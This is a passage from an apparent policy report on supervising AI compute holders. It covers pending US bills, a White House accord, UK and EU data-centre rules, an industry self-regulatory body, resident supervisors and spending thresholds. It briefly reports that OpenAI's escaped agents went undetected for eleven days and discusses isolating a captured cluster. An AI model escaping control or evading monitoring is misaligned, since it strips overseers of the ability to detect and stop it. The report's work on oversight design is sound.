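Congress has passed none of these bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The proposals also differ on state laws. None of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state rules, but a Senate draft from September would (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington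 block unsafe models*).

The White House accord is moving faster. President Trump and six companies signed it in September, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a review by an independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

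The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest American owners of AI compute, have not signed. To use the accord for compute, the government could ask those three to join and ask every signatory's auditor to check who can start, stop or reassign the machines. But the companies choose their own auditors and face no legal penalty for a bad result.

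### British and European rules for data centres

The UK government classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The classification mainly gives operators government support during incidents and imposes no legal duties.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026, would impose duties on data centres. As introduced, it covers those of 1 megawatt or more that serve outside customers, as well as large in-house ones, so it would apply to any large site Holder B had in Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise these data centres, and fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers to essential services, much as the Treasury does in finance.

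Under the bill, ministers could order a company to act against a threat to national security. This power would be more useful in a capture than any in the UK's financial regime, because ministers could tell the operator to isolate its machines. The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations, so some duties would not start as soon as Parliament passed it.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive already requires large cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and plan for continuity. Authorities can inspect them, issue binding instructions and impose fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €2 billion, four times the most it could pay in DORA penalties over six months.

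Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not finished. A cloud company answers to the country of its main EU office, so a small country's cybersecurity agency could have the main responsibility for a company that serves the whole EU. For several American cloud companies, that country is probably Ireland or Luxembourg, both of which were among the 19.

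The Commission announced the planned Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It delayed its proposal from around the end of 2025 into 2026, and EU laws usually take a year or more to negotiate once proposed, so the Act is not yet in force. The Act could also help with supervision. European inspectors could inspect more machines if more were in Europe, and the EU could require sound access controls in return for faster permits or public money.

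### An industry body under government supervision

Governments also have to decide who would supervise compute holders. One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Membership is compulsory, members fund the body, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can change its rules. Google proposed a similar body for frontier AI in June 2026. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another.

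The main advantage is expertise. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. A body with 200 of them would cost $200 million a year, or 0.02% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI estimates the industry invests annually. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on compute providers, who would pass it on to their customers. The levy would have to cover chips that a company uses itself, or Holder B would pay nothing.

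Such a body could also write rules faster than a government agency, but its members may prefer to write one easy set of rules and stop. Thomas proposes letting the supervising agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response is inadequate.

The obvious danger is that industry could capture the supervisor. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, so the industry needs to persuade only two public members to win a vote. Thomas wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three, and would require majority support from both groups to appoint new independent members. This would keep out the industry's friends, but also anyone the companies strongly disliked. The companies' recent lobbying is concerning. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill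 Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A private board does have more protection from politicians. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss this board.

The electricity industry is a closer model for compute than stockbroking. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also works under a federal agency, writes reliability standards for the companies that run the power grid. Its rules cover physical machines whose failures can spread. Thomas's AI body, by contrast, would admit only companies with a model trained on 10^26 operations or more, so Oracle could pay the levy without being subject to the rules.

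An industry body of compute holders could write resilience standards, organise joint exercises and manage the shared reserve of chips for hospitals and other urgent users. Rivals that privately agreed how much capacity to leave idle could break American antitrust law, and Thomas's proposal includes an exemption for safety coordination. The body would be a poor choice for issuing emergency orders, because a captured cluster would have to be isolated within minutes and Thomas expects the body to settle most disputes by negotiation, with appeals to its board, the supervising agency and then a court.

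### Supervisors who stay

Under continuous supervision, a government permanently assigns staff to one company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American banking groups. These teams read daily and weekly reports, meet managers regularly and can ask for almost any document. The EU's joint examination teams work similarly, but follow a yearly plan.

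Staff who know a company well are more likely to notice when something is wrong. In July 2026, eleven days passed before OpenAI's monitoring picked up its escaped agents. A team that inspected for 30 days a year, starting on a random date, would have had only about an 11% chance of overlapping with any of those days:

(30 + 11 − 1) / 365 ≈ 0.11

A permanent team would certainly have been there, though it might have missed the agents too.

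Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes an oversight team for each large developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's oversight teams, and separate government staff to test models. Senior officials could immediately halt development or use of a dangerous model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would suit compute well, because operators could stop first and contest the order afterwards. The proposal covers only developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year, so a compute law would need its own list of companies.

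Assigning 20 supervisors to each of the five largest American compute owners would take 100 staff. Any of these governments could afford that many, but recruiting them on civil service pay would be harder.

Supervisors stationed permanently at a company can come to see things as it does, or hope for a job there, and outsiders can't easily tell because most of the work is confidential. Bank supervisors can take precautions, such as moving staff to another company at least every five years and making them wait before taking a job at one they supervised. They can also examine the same subject at every company at once. For compute, a team could compare how many people at each holder have administrator access, and an unusually lenient supervisor would stand out.

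Dedicated staff are the best choice for inspecting compute holders, reviewing their maps and self-assessments, and issuing orders to stop. They would also be well placed to take the one-hour telephone call after an intrusion, since they would already know whom to call back.

### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI law should cover large developers as companies, whichever models they make. For example, a law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or compute.

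The main argument against compute thresholds is that the computing power used in training has become a poor measure of a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, did better than many larger ones at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in a Californian bill of the time. Training is also hard to define. A law would have to settle whether to count runs that failed halfway and the computing used to generate training data, and companies would have a reason to favour definitions that kept them just under the limit.

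They also think a law that regulates the whole company could cover matters beyond the models themselves, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by insiders. These measures are close to the controls that would prevent a capture of compute.

Congress has started to use the idea. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorted developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates spent on AI development over 36 months (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by splitting up.

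Research spending would be the wrong trigger for compute, because Oracle can own a vast number of chips without doing much AI research. The yearly rental value of the chips would work better, whether a company owns or rents them. One percent of the world's AI compute in July 2026 was about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Using the rental value from the earlier discussion of penalties, those chips would earn:

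440,000 × $74 a day × 365 ≈ $12 billion a year

A threshold of $12 billion would include Holder A, Holder B and OpenAI, which plans to spend about four times that amount on compute in 2026. Regulators could check each company's figure against its accounts and contracts, which auditors already examine. The threshold would need regular updating because chip prices change and the world's total is growing quickly.

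Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal specifies who must follow the rules but not who enforces them, so a legislature could combine it with either kind of supervisor.

| | Industry body | Permanent government staff | Company-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong, because it can pay well | Strong on each company, but recruitment is hard | Fewer technical judgements about individual models |
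| Speed | Quick to write rules, slow to punish | Quick to notice problems and give orders | Quick to apply once the threshold is in law |
| Independence | More from politicians, less from industry | More from industry, less from politicians | Depends on who enforces them |
| How industry could capture it | Through votes and funding | Through friendships and job offers | By lobbying over the threshold |
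| Parts of the financial model it could take on | Resilience standards, joint tests, spare capacity | Inspection, incident reports, sanctions | Designation |

None of the three fits exit planning well. An industry body could agree on common formats for moving data between holders, but its members would have little interest in making it easy for customers to leave. The government's staff would have to test how easily customers can leave by choosing one and watching it move to another holder.
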